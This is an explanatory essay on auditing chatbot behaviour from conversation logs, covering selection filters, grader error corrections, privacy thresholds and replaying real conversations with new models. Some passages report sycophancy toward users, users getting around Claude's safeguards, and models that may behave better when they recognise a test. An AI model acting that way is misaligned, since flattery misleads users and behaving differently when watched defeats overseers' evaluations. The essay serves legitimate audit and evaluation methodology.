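Many studies of AI use keep only conversations related to work. This makes sense when the question is about work, because the filter then defines the target population. An economist who wants to know which occupations use AI to draft contracts doesn't need conversations about holidays and breakups, and including them would shrink every occupation's share.

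Company studies often link conversations to work through O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three such studies. Anthropic had Claude place about 1 million conversations in a hierarchy of O*NET tasks. Microsoft matched about 200,000 conversations to the best-fitting work activity, and OpenAI did the same with about 1 million, each using a language model of its choice. A conversation can match a work activity even if the user isn't working. For example, a parent's conversation about planning dinner may match a cook's task, so an auditor who wants only paid work also needs to classify the user's purpose.

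A work filter can remove a large share of all use. The AI Observatory, a public project released in August 2026, collects conversations that people agreed to share with researchers. The journalist Eileen Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that the project's researchers combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, covering 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Secondary accounts say Anthropic's work filter removed 48 percent of these conversations, or about 11,800.

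The share in Claude's own traffic could be quite different. Anthropic points out that public datasets lean toward casual use, so a work filter would remove more of their conversations than of Claude's. The filter could remove even more in some countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and that coursework was about as common as work. If the remaining conversations divide evenly between coursework and work, a strict work filter would keep only about a fifth of all conversations.

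Work conversations can mislead an auditor about how a model treats its users in general. They leave out personal conversations, including the relationship questions that produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations with Claude. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of work conversations and 3 percent of the others. If the filter removes the 48 percent of conversations that aren't about work, the audit reports a rate of 1 percent, while the true overall rate is 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 3, or about 2 percent.

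A filter that removes few conversations can still have a large effect if they are the ones that matter to the audit. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic first removed those that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 percent of the total. The exclusion probably changes little for most of what the study examines, such as how much control people keep over a task.

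The same exclusion would cause auditors to greatly underestimate how often Claude resists users, because Claude mostly does so when they request prohibited content. In a hypothetical sample, 5 percent of conversations involve prohibited requests, and the model strongly resists in 40 percent of those. That accounts for 2 percentage points of an overall strong-resistance rate of 3 percent. Removing the conversations with prohibited requests would lower the reported rate to about 1.1 percent.

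### How requiring several turns removes refusals

Some studies keep only conversations in which the user wrote more than once. The model's first reply affects whether the user writes again, so this filter selects on that reply even though it involves no classifier and no check of the reply's content.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this effect for refusals by using the randomness in models' replies. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so some of the difference between refused and answered users comes from chance. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because people who make risky requests may be more persistent to begin with.

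The study covers 15 older models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. For each conversation with a potentially risky first message, the method works in four steps:

1. A language model labels whether the first reply was a refusal.
2. An embedding and a risk score describe the content of the user's message.
3. One statistical model uses that description to predict whether the user will write again, and another predicts whether the AI will refuse.
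4. The analysis combines the two predictions to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance of a second message.

Four of the models appear in two samples, which makes 19 combinations of model and sample. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again, by 2.9 percentage points (GPT-4o) to 17.4 points (the original GPT-4 of March 2023). The other six showed no statistically distinguishable effect. For GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the estimate was a reduction of 0.2 points, with an interval from a reduction of 0.7 to an increase of 0.3.

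These estimates depend on the embedding and risk score capturing everything that affects both refusal and persistence. For example, a phrase typical of jailbreaks might make refusal more likely and also be more common among users who keep trying. Kireyev calculates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result.

If r is the share of conversations that begin with a refusal, the share among those with a second user message is

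r × c_ref / (r × c_ref + (1 − r) × c_ans)

where c_ref and c_ans are the shares of users who write again after a refusal and after an answer. In this illustration, the model refuses 20 percent of first requests, and half of the users who get an answer write again. The size of the drop varies over the range that Kireyev found:

| Drop in users who write again after a refusal | Refusal rate after requiring two user messages |
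|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| 2.9 points | 19.1% |
| 10 points | 16.7% |
| 17.4 points | 14.0% |

Two models with the same refusal rate could therefore appear to differ by 6 points, only because one model's users give up more easily.

The bias can also go the other way. The formula uses the observed shares of users who write again, which depend on who gets refused as well as how a refusal affects them. In Kireyev's sample of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated effect of a refusal on writing again was positive, though very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the request. In a group like that, requiring a second message could make refusals look more common than they are. An auditor can check for this by comparing refusal rates before and after applying the requirement.

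In an extreme case, the requirement removes a whole model. Every WildChat conversation with OpenAI's o1-mini ended after the first reply, so Kireyev had to leave the model out.

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) measures how earlier messages change a model's answer, so it includes only conversations with at least two user messages. It also explicitly excludes self-harm, dangerous wrongdoing, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, among other things. Of 1,477 conversations in its commercial source, 544 met all the rules. The topic exclusions protect privacy and avoid cases that would need specialist reviewers, but they mean that the results don't show how context affects answers about an overdose or an eviction.

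*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) studies how users scrutinize what chatbots tell them. It keeps only replies immediately followed by a user message, so it leaves out any reply that ends a conversation. If a user noticed an error in that reply and left, or checked the answer elsewhere, the data doesn't show that they questioned it.

### What "Invisible Failures" measured

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) reports some kind of failure in 63 percent of 100,000 WildChat conversations. Of those failures, 79 percent were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. A further 12 percent were visible and 9 percent were mixed. Exclusions and conversation length both matter for interpreting these figures.

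Potts and Sudhof started with 478,498 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They removed conversations in which the AI refused immediately, with no substantive exchange to analyze, and those that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. They drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the failures, and GPT-5.4 gave the same label in 94 percent of a test sample.

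The 63 percent is therefore a failure rate for ordinary English conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a free research website. It excludes successful jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model refused immediately. According to the paper, the immediate refusals usually came from invalid input, so leaving them out is reasonable for studying how exchanges go wrong. But some refusals of legitimate requests are failures that users notice, so removing them would tend to raise the share of failures that are invisible.

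Conversation length has a clearer effect. In 63 percent of the sample, the user wrote only once and so couldn't complain about the reply. Almost any failure in these conversations counts as invisible. The invisible share of failures drops from 79 to 50 percent when only conversations with several turns are counted. The 79 percent figure shows how many failures a company would miss if it looked only for complaints, and the 50 percent figure is closer to how often users stay silent about a failure when they continue the conversation.

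Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failure rates fell considerably, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. That high share of invisible failures is largely a result of the selection, because the users never saw the new replies, so it provides little evidence about how often people notice the newer models' mistakes.

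### A procedure for filtering

An auditor can't always avoid filtering, but can measure most of what a filter does. Four steps cover the problems described above:

1. **Filter on requests where possible.** Give the classifier only the user's first message, or only the conversation up to the message whose reply the auditor will grade. If the question requires reading the reply, as in a study of what a model says when it gives advice, state that condition in the claim.
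2. **Count every exclusion.** Report how many conversations each rule removed, separately for each model. A large difference between models, like the one between Opus and Sonnet, is a warning that the comparison may involve different requests.
3. **Label a random sample of the excluded conversations.** Use the same grader as for the included ones, and have people check some of its labels if privacy rules allow. This shows what the filter missed.
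4. **Rerun the analysis under a looser and a stricter filter.** Choose both versions before seeing the results.

The counts are especially important when a study uses several filters in a row. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which builds a set of test questions from WildChat, started with about 3.2 million conversations. Keeping only English and removing duplicates left 1,442,077, and a classifier for casual conversation reduced this to 560,969 before the main filters began. If each of three filters keeps 90 percent of the relevant conversations, and their errors are independent, only 73 percent pass all three. It therefore helps to make the early filters broad, as *EUDAIMONIA* did with the first pass of its main filters.

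The sample of excluded conversations need not be large. If 4.6 percent of the conversations that Huang and colleagues dropped were subjective, a random sample of 2,000 would be enough to estimate that share to within about 0.9 points. Finding rare behaviors takes a larger sample, but running the privacy tool on 10,000 more conversations would cost about five dollars at the price Tamkin and colleagues reported in 2024.

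For the last step, an auditor using the subjectivity scale could loosen the filter by including the "mostly objective" level and tighten it by keeping only "purely subjective" conversations. This requires saving the level for each conversation instead of just a yes or no. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Filter | Strong resistance, model A | Strong resistance, model B |
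|---|---|---|
| Looser: levels 2 to 4 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Original: levels 3 and 4 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Stricter: level 4 only | 6.2% | 5.7% |

Both rates more than double between the loosest and strictest filters, so they are hard to interpret without knowing which conversations were counted. Model B resists more often under two of the filters and slightly less under the third. The auditor could report that B resists more across the broader range of conversations, but not that it does so on the most personal questions.

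Even if all three versions agree, the models' replies may still affect which conversations are kept, because the same classifier reads the same replies each time. To test for this, the auditor can add a fourth version that reads only the first message. If the models rank in a different order under that version, their replies may have influenced the original filter, and the auditor should check the conversations on which the two filters disagree.

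## Errors in labeling and omissions from released results

A grader miscategorizes some of the conversations that pass the inclusion filter. The company then removes small categories from the results under its privacy rules, and its staff may delete others that could help people misuse the model. These errors and omissions most affect rare behaviors, which are often the ones an audit most needs to measure.

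### Why most flags for a rare behavior are wrong

Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. The grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent (it catches nine in ten true cases) and a specificity of 99.9 percent (it wrongly flags one non-case in a thousand). With these invented rates, 100,000 conversations divide as follows:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
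|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Grader does not | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is 109 per 100,000, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8 percent of the flags are right. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula. With θ for the true rate, se for sensitivity and sp for specificity,

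share of flags that are right = se × θ / (se × θ + (1 − sp) × (1 − θ))

For even half of the flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.991 percent.

False alarms also hide changes in behavior. If the dangerous behavior became twice as common, the measured rate would rise only from 109 to 118 per 100,000. If the auditor switched to a grader with a specificity of 99.8 percent, the measured rate would nearly double, to 209, with no change in the model.

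Few audits check specificity closely enough to detect such problems. To be 95 percent confident that a grader wrongly flags fewer than one non-case in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 non-cases and find no false alarms. Huang and colleagues' reviewers read 80 conversations and disagreed with the grader on about eight. If two or three of those eight were false reports of strong resistance, false alarms alone could account for the published rate of 3.0 percent. This is an extreme case, but the overall agreement rate doesn't rule it out.

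### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can work back to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review it. With p for the measured rate, the method solves p = se × θ + (1 − sp) × (1 − θ) for θ, as in the earlier calculation for the subjectivity filter:

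θ = (p + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

In the example, (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899 is 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000, which is the true rate.

In practice the auditor has to estimate both error rates from a validation sample, a set of conversations that people and the grader have both labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for language-model graders. For a rare behavior, a tiny error in the estimated specificity changes the answer completely. The measured rate here is always 109 per 100,000:

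| Specificity the auditor assumes | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −1 |
| 99.90% | 10 |
| 99.92% | 32 |
| 99.95% | 66 |

Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. For n graded conversations and a validation sample with m true cases and r non-cases,

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + se(1 − se)θ²/m + sp(1 − sp)(1 − θ)²/r] / (se + sp − 1)²

With 300,000 graded conversations, 100 validated cases and 10,000 validated non-cases, the corrected rate is 10 per 100,000 with a margin of ±70. Almost all of the margin comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate. Edwards and colleagues show the same problem in real data from an East African health study, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this rate to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly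 because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV.

Having people read the flagged conversations is often better. In the example, the grader flags about 327 of the 300,000 conversations, and reviewers would confirm about 27. Dividing 27 by the sensitivity of 90 percent gives 30 cases, or 10 per 100,000, with a margin of roughly ±4. The auditor no longer needs to know the specificity, but still has to estimate the sensitivity by searching for missed cases among the conversations that the grader didn't flag.

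### When the correction fails

A negative corrected rate like the one in the table means the measured rate is lower than false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model's specificity in a validation set was 96.8 percent, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs. A zero produced this way doesn't show that the behavior never occurs.

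The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is barely better than chance, because the denominator, se + sp − 1, is then close to zero. A grader that misses most defects causes a related problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge that caught about 20 percent of the known types of defect in AI agents handling transactions. If a judge with that sensitivity flagged one case in ten, the corrected defect rate would be 29 to 56 percent, depending on the exact error rates. The paper calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration, partly because the 20 percent is a share of defect types, while the correction needs a rate per turn. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate.

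A less visible failure occurs when an auditor measures a grader's error rates on one set of conversations and applies them to a set where they differ. In this invented comparison, the auditor validates the grader on model A's conversations and uses the same error rates for model B. The grader's sensitivity is 80 percent for both models, but its specificity is 98 percent for A and 95 percent for B, perhaps because B's polite hedging resembles a refusal.

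| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Measured rate | 5.9% | 8.0% |
| Rate corrected with A's error rates | 5.0% | 7.7% |

Model B misbehaves less, but the raw figures make it look worse by 2.1 points, and the correction widens that gap to 2.7. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real test data. For one judge grading biology answers, se + sp − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In the study's most severe case, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting a comparison.

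### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The grader labels every conversation, and people label a small random sample of the same conversations. The sample shows how far off the grader is on average:

estimate = machine rate in all conversations + (human rate in the sample − machine rate in the sample)

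Suppose the grader flags 5.0 percent of 300,000 conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 52, while people find 34 true cases, 28 of which the grader also flagged. Correcting the grader's overall rate by the difference between the two rates in the sample gives an estimate of 5.0 + (3.4 − 5.2) = 3.2 percent. If the human labels are correct, this method is right on average whatever mistakes the grader makes.

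It can still be less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a factor λ that controls how much the machine labels count:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate in all conversations − machine rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. PPI++ sets λ from the data to minimize the margin.

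| Method | Estimate | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 3.4% | ±1.12 points |
| Original method (λ = 1) | 3.2% | ±1.07 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.53) | 3.3% | ±0.85 points |

In this example, the 300,000 machine labels improve the estimate about as much as 740 more human labels would. The gain depends on how closely the machine labels agree with the human labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ does worse than human labels alone if the correlation between human and machine labels is too low for the number of human labels, n. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 with 27 human labels and 0.1 with 102.

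This method also fails for rare behaviors unless the human-labeled sample is very large. At a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of containing no true case. If the grader also flags none of the 1,000, which happens about a third of the time, the sample contains no grader errors and the original method leaves the estimate at 109 per 100,000. One false alarm in the sample lowers the estimate to 9, and two lower it to −91. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports severe undercoverage for rare events when labels are limited, meaning the intervals contain the true value much less often than they should.

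Prediction-powered inference also needs a random, human-labeled sample of the conversations being studied. Conversations that users submit as feedback, like those that Huang and colleagues' reviewers read, aren't a random sample. However good the sample is, it can't correct for accounts or weeks that the sampling frame left out.

Human labels may not be a reliable standard for checking a classifier. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, notes that some sessions may be too long and complex for people to label accurately. Anthropic compared its classifier with automatic records instead. More than 90 percent of the sessions that the classifier labeled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in those records. This figure doesn't account for such sessions that the classifier missed. The same check isn't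 possible for a behavior like sycophancy, which automatic records don't capture.

### Errors that follow the structure of a conversation

A correction can give the right overall rate and still produce a false pattern within it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, give a small hypothetical example about comments in an online discussion. Exactly 10 percent are toxic at every depth, from opening comments (depth 0) to the sixth level of replies. A labeler catches 80 percent of toxic comments at every depth, but it wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless opening comments and one point more at each further level. If the depths are equally common, its average false-alarm rate is 8 percent. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with that average gives:

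| Depth | True rate | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 10% | 17.9% | 13.8% |

The correction gives the right average but steepens the false rise from 0.9 to 1.25 points per level. Dividing by se + sp − 1 restores a real trend flattened by errors that are the same everywhere, but it also enlarges a trend that the errors created.

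Yue and Vance studied 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had labeled for toxicity. They found that Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to mistake the word "you" for hostility. It rated "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 points per level in Haiku's labels, while it fell slightly, by 0.12 points, in the crowd's. Correcting for Haiku's error rates increased the false trend to 2.02 points per level.

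Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the threads to separate the effect of the word from whatever else comes with addressing someone. This removed two thirds of the distortion. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the distortion worse, and so did letting it reason for longer before answering.

Yue and Vance also simulated the correction for 471 combinations of labeler, dataset and pattern, using 2,000 human labels in each run. For 89 percent of the combinations, the 95 percent interval contained the value from human labels in fewer than 90 percent of the runs. High overall agreement with human labels does little to prevent this, because it doesn't show where the errors fall.

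Yue and Vance's method resembles prediction-powered inference, but it samples more heavily from the comments that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. Each comment has a known chance of selection, and the calculation weights its human label by one over that chance. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. In simulations with 250 labels, the method's intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. Intervals from PPI++, which samples uniformly, contained it 89 percent of the time on average and 55 percent in the worst case.

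The "you" error did not appear in the one set of chatbot dialogues that Yue and Vance tested, so auditors shouldn't assume that their graders make that error. But other errors do depend on the content of chatbot conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They used Claude's own ratings of concern as the standard, so the comparison is approximate. Still, an auditor using those classifiers to compare harm across topics would probably overstate it in games and understate it in translation. Anthropic's finding that sycophancy is most common in conversations about spirituality and relationships could have a similar weakness if the grader tends to label warmth as flattery.

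### Anthropic's guidance on its own tool

In August 2026 Anthropic published advice it had written for outside researchers on interpreting results from Anthropic Insights. Anthropic warns that a question requiring an answer for every conversation will get one, even when nothing in the conversation supports it. If the question is what the model did wrong, Claude will find something, however small. Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from the answers to such questions. It recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to select relevant conversations.

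Cluster names can also exaggerate harm. The prompt used to generate them tells Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to characterize harm. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A name also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster, so a typical one may be much milder. The summaries that the tool sorts can exaggerate harm too. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries and rated 96 percent of them accurate, but summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests and usually kept the more harmful ones.

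The size of an open-ended cluster can also mislead, because clusters vary between runs and because the tool assigns each conversation to only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. It advises measuring prevalence with fixed categories and reading the open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains.

Fixed categories avoid the problem of shifting clusters, but the labels can still be wrong. The tool's published accuracy figures cover only topics. The closest thing to a test of behavior compared Claude's harm ratings with human ratings of the same 200 conversations. The rank correlation was 0.84, so Claude ranked the conversations in roughly the same order as the humans did, but the correlation doesn't measure sensitivity or specificity.

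Testing a question on public data may not reveal the errors it will cause on other data. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all results from one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused errors in the tool's output.

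### How minimum sizes hide rare behaviors

The minimum cluster sizes in Anthropic's tool create a selection effect, because whether a behavior appears in the results depends on how common it is and how many people it involves. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers could extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. The following invented audit of 250,000 conversations uses that minimum and also requires 20 accounts:

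| Harmful behavior | Conversations | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, all in one cluster | 400 | 350 | Released |
| Split evenly among three clusters | 90 | 80 | Dropped: 30 conversations in each |
| Concentrated in a few heavy users | 60 | 3 | Dropped: too few accounts |
| Rare | 25 | 25 | Dropped: too few conversations |

The released results include only 400 of the 575 harmful conversations, a rate of 160 per 100,000 conversations instead of 230. The tool sometimes merges small clusters instead of dropping them, which keeps their conversations in the total but puts them under a description that covers several different activities.

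False alarms can push the count for a rare behavior above the minimum for release. The dangerous behavior from the start of this section would occur in only 25 of 250,000 conversations, so a perfect grader would flag too few for the result to be released. The imperfect grader would flag about 272, which is enough, but only about 22 of those flags would be correct.

These rules exist because even a summary can identify someone. Anthropic wants to prevent readers from learning, for example, that a particular person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude, or something sensitive about the members of one local congregation. A cluster that describes an unusual situation shared by only a few people can identify them even without names. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free-text descriptions, so the tool combines several imperfect safeguards.

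### Redacted clusters

Anthropic also withholds some results for safety reasons. Its staff read every open-ended cluster before sharing results with three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The staff redacted or removed clusters that described how users got around Claude's safeguards, but released most of those that showed only what users were attempting.

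| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These clusters were larger than average in all three studies, and more than twice as large in Stanford's, so this loss isn't limited to rare behavior. It could greatly affect an audit of misbehavior, because a model is more likely to misbehave when a user has defeated its safeguards. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the conversations in redacted clusters and 1 percent of the others. If the redacted clusters hold 4.28 percent of all conversations, the true rate is about 1.8 percent, but the rate in the visible clusters is only 1 percent.

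### What an audit can still report

An auditor can recover some of this information without seeing private conversations. By asking one yes-or-no question about a behavior, the auditor can count all its cases together, so the 90 conversations split among three clusters in the example would exceed the minimum. A larger sample also helps, because a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would produce about 70 cases in a sample of 700,000, enough to pass a minimum of 50 almost every time.

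The auditor should publish the minimum sizes and the share of conversations in dropped, merged and redacted clusters. If a category is missing, the auditor should not claim that the behavior never happens, since Tamkin and colleagues say their tool cannot prove that a pattern is absent. If a fixed category was omitted for having fewer than 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, the auditor can report that the grader flagged fewer than 20 per 100,000. The auditor cannot infer this limit if the category was omitted for having too few accounts, because a few accounts can have many conversations.

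Anthropic can count rare cases internally. Tamkin and colleagues report that its safety investigations don't apply the minimum sizes, and that only a small number of authorized staff have access. Those staff could release a single total, such as 27 confirmed cases in 300,000 conversations, without describing any of them. Anthropic accepts that readers can sometimes work out a missing count. If a table for 100 conversations shows 70 percent with low frustration and 29 percent with medium, the remaining conversation must have high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organization.

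Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. A behavior could then drop out of the published results even if it is as common as before, so an auditor comparing two years should apply the higher minimum to both.

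## Audits from outside the company

Outside researchers usually can't sample production traffic, so they rely on public collections of conversations, chat histories that users donate or sell, or analyses that a company runs for them. In each case, someone else has already decided which conversations the researchers will see.

### How conversations get into public collections

The logs in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M come from public websites that offered free access to chatbots in return for the logs. WildChat's users had to consent explicitly before using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. On the LMSYS site, consent was part of the terms of use, and nobody had to register. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes most of the site's users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The site attracted them with leaderboards and a page for comparing two anonymous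 models side by side. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model, mainly because it was the site's default. Some groups of near-identical messages probably came from scripts.

ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots let users publish a conversation as a web page. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for conversations that people had chosen to publish this way. They collected 142,808 conversations with five products from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 72 percent came from ChatGPT and only 946 came from Claude.

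| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How conversations got in | Free access, explicit consent | Free access, consent through terms of use | Users published a link |
| Average turns per conversation | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| User messages flagged as toxic | 6.05% | 3.08% | 2.9% |
| Replies flagged as toxic | 5.18% | 4.12% | 3.2% |

The toxicity rates all come from OpenAI's moderation tool, but the WildChat rates are for an earlier version of the collection. The public release of the newest version, WildChat-4.8M, omits 1.54 million toxic conversations. Yan and colleagues list 3,199,860 conversations for this release, so about a third of the full collection is missing. An auditor who used it to estimate how often a model writes hateful or sexual content would probably get far too low a rate, because the requests most likely to produce such content are gone. LMSYS-Chat-1M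 kept its unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them.

Yan and colleagues point out that people who know researchers will read their chats may behave differently, which could affect WildChat. ShareChat avoids this problem, since people usually decide to share a conversation after having it. But by then they have seen the replies, so the behavior an auditor wants to measure can affect which conversations get into the data.

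Suppose a model makes an absurd error in 5 percent of conversations, and users publish one in 1,000 of the conversations without such an error. If they publish errors five times as often because they are funny, errors will make up about 21 percent of the published conversations. If they publish errors half as often because the conversation was useless, the figure will be 2.6 percent. The published links don't show which of these habits was more common among users.

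The mix of products also depends largely on which conversations researchers happen to find. *sharetrawl*, an extension of ShareChat that had reached 244,484 conversations by September 2026, used a language model to flag harmful conversations. It flagged 10.4 percent of Grok conversations, 4.1 percent of ChatGPT conversations, and 6.15 percent overall. Grok supplied a third of the collection, and without it the overall rate would be about 4.1 percent.

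The same measure can give noticeably different results on two collections. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* found that users checked or challenged the chatbot's claims in 30.3 percent of the relevant exchanges in ShareChat and 25.2 percent of those in WildChat. The collections also contain different models, and the ShareChat conversations in the study were about twice as long, so the gap can't be attributed to how people joined.

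### Paid and donated histories

A panel recruits people first and then collects their conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States, whom the data company Measure Protocol had recruited and paid. The histories covered July to October 2025 and contained more than 1.1 million user messages.

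Panels link each conversation to a known participant, so an auditor can calculate rates per user, follow people over time and, if the panel records age or education, compare its members with the population. WildChat and ShareChat offer little of this. Panel members also used the ordinary product, with its usual features and instructions, instead of a research website.

The main weakness of panels that collect chat histories is that people choose whether to join. Someone who discusses an affair or a criminal charge with a chatbot may refuse to share the transcripts, even for payment. Free-access sites have a similar problem, but their users can ask harmless questions there and take private ones to another chatbot. A panel that asks for a full history may lose those people entirely. Rutgers University's panel of 73,852 people gives more precise estimates but could still miss the same kinds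 of people.

Combining datasets doesn't necessarily remove this selection bias. The AI Observatory pools seven datasets, but if people with sensitive conversations avoided all seven, the pooled data will underrepresent them too.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Public collections also go out of date, because their replies come from models that companies have since replaced. An auditor can keep the users' messages and have a current model write new replies. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach, which they call deployment simulation, first on the company's own logs and then on WildChat. It works in five steps:

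1. Draw user messages at random from a recent model's conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message. This part is the opening.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that the existing categories don't cover.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each category and measure how often the grader flags the replies. These rates are the forecast.
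5. After the release, apply the same prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and real openings make tests harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones. In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

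Simulation is harder when the model uses tools, because the new model may request a file or run a command that the old one didn't. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the audit is meant to predict. For coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time at first. That rose to 49.5 percent when the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A result of 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

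### The blinded forecast for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior in 20 categories. They submitted the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

They also registered three hypotheses:

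| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The simulation is more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates will continue | Not supported (p = 0.66) |
| It is more accurate than forecasts from prompts that had caused failures before | Favored the simulation (p = 0.047), but not a confirmatory result |
| No new kind of misbehavior occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies | Consistent with the audit |

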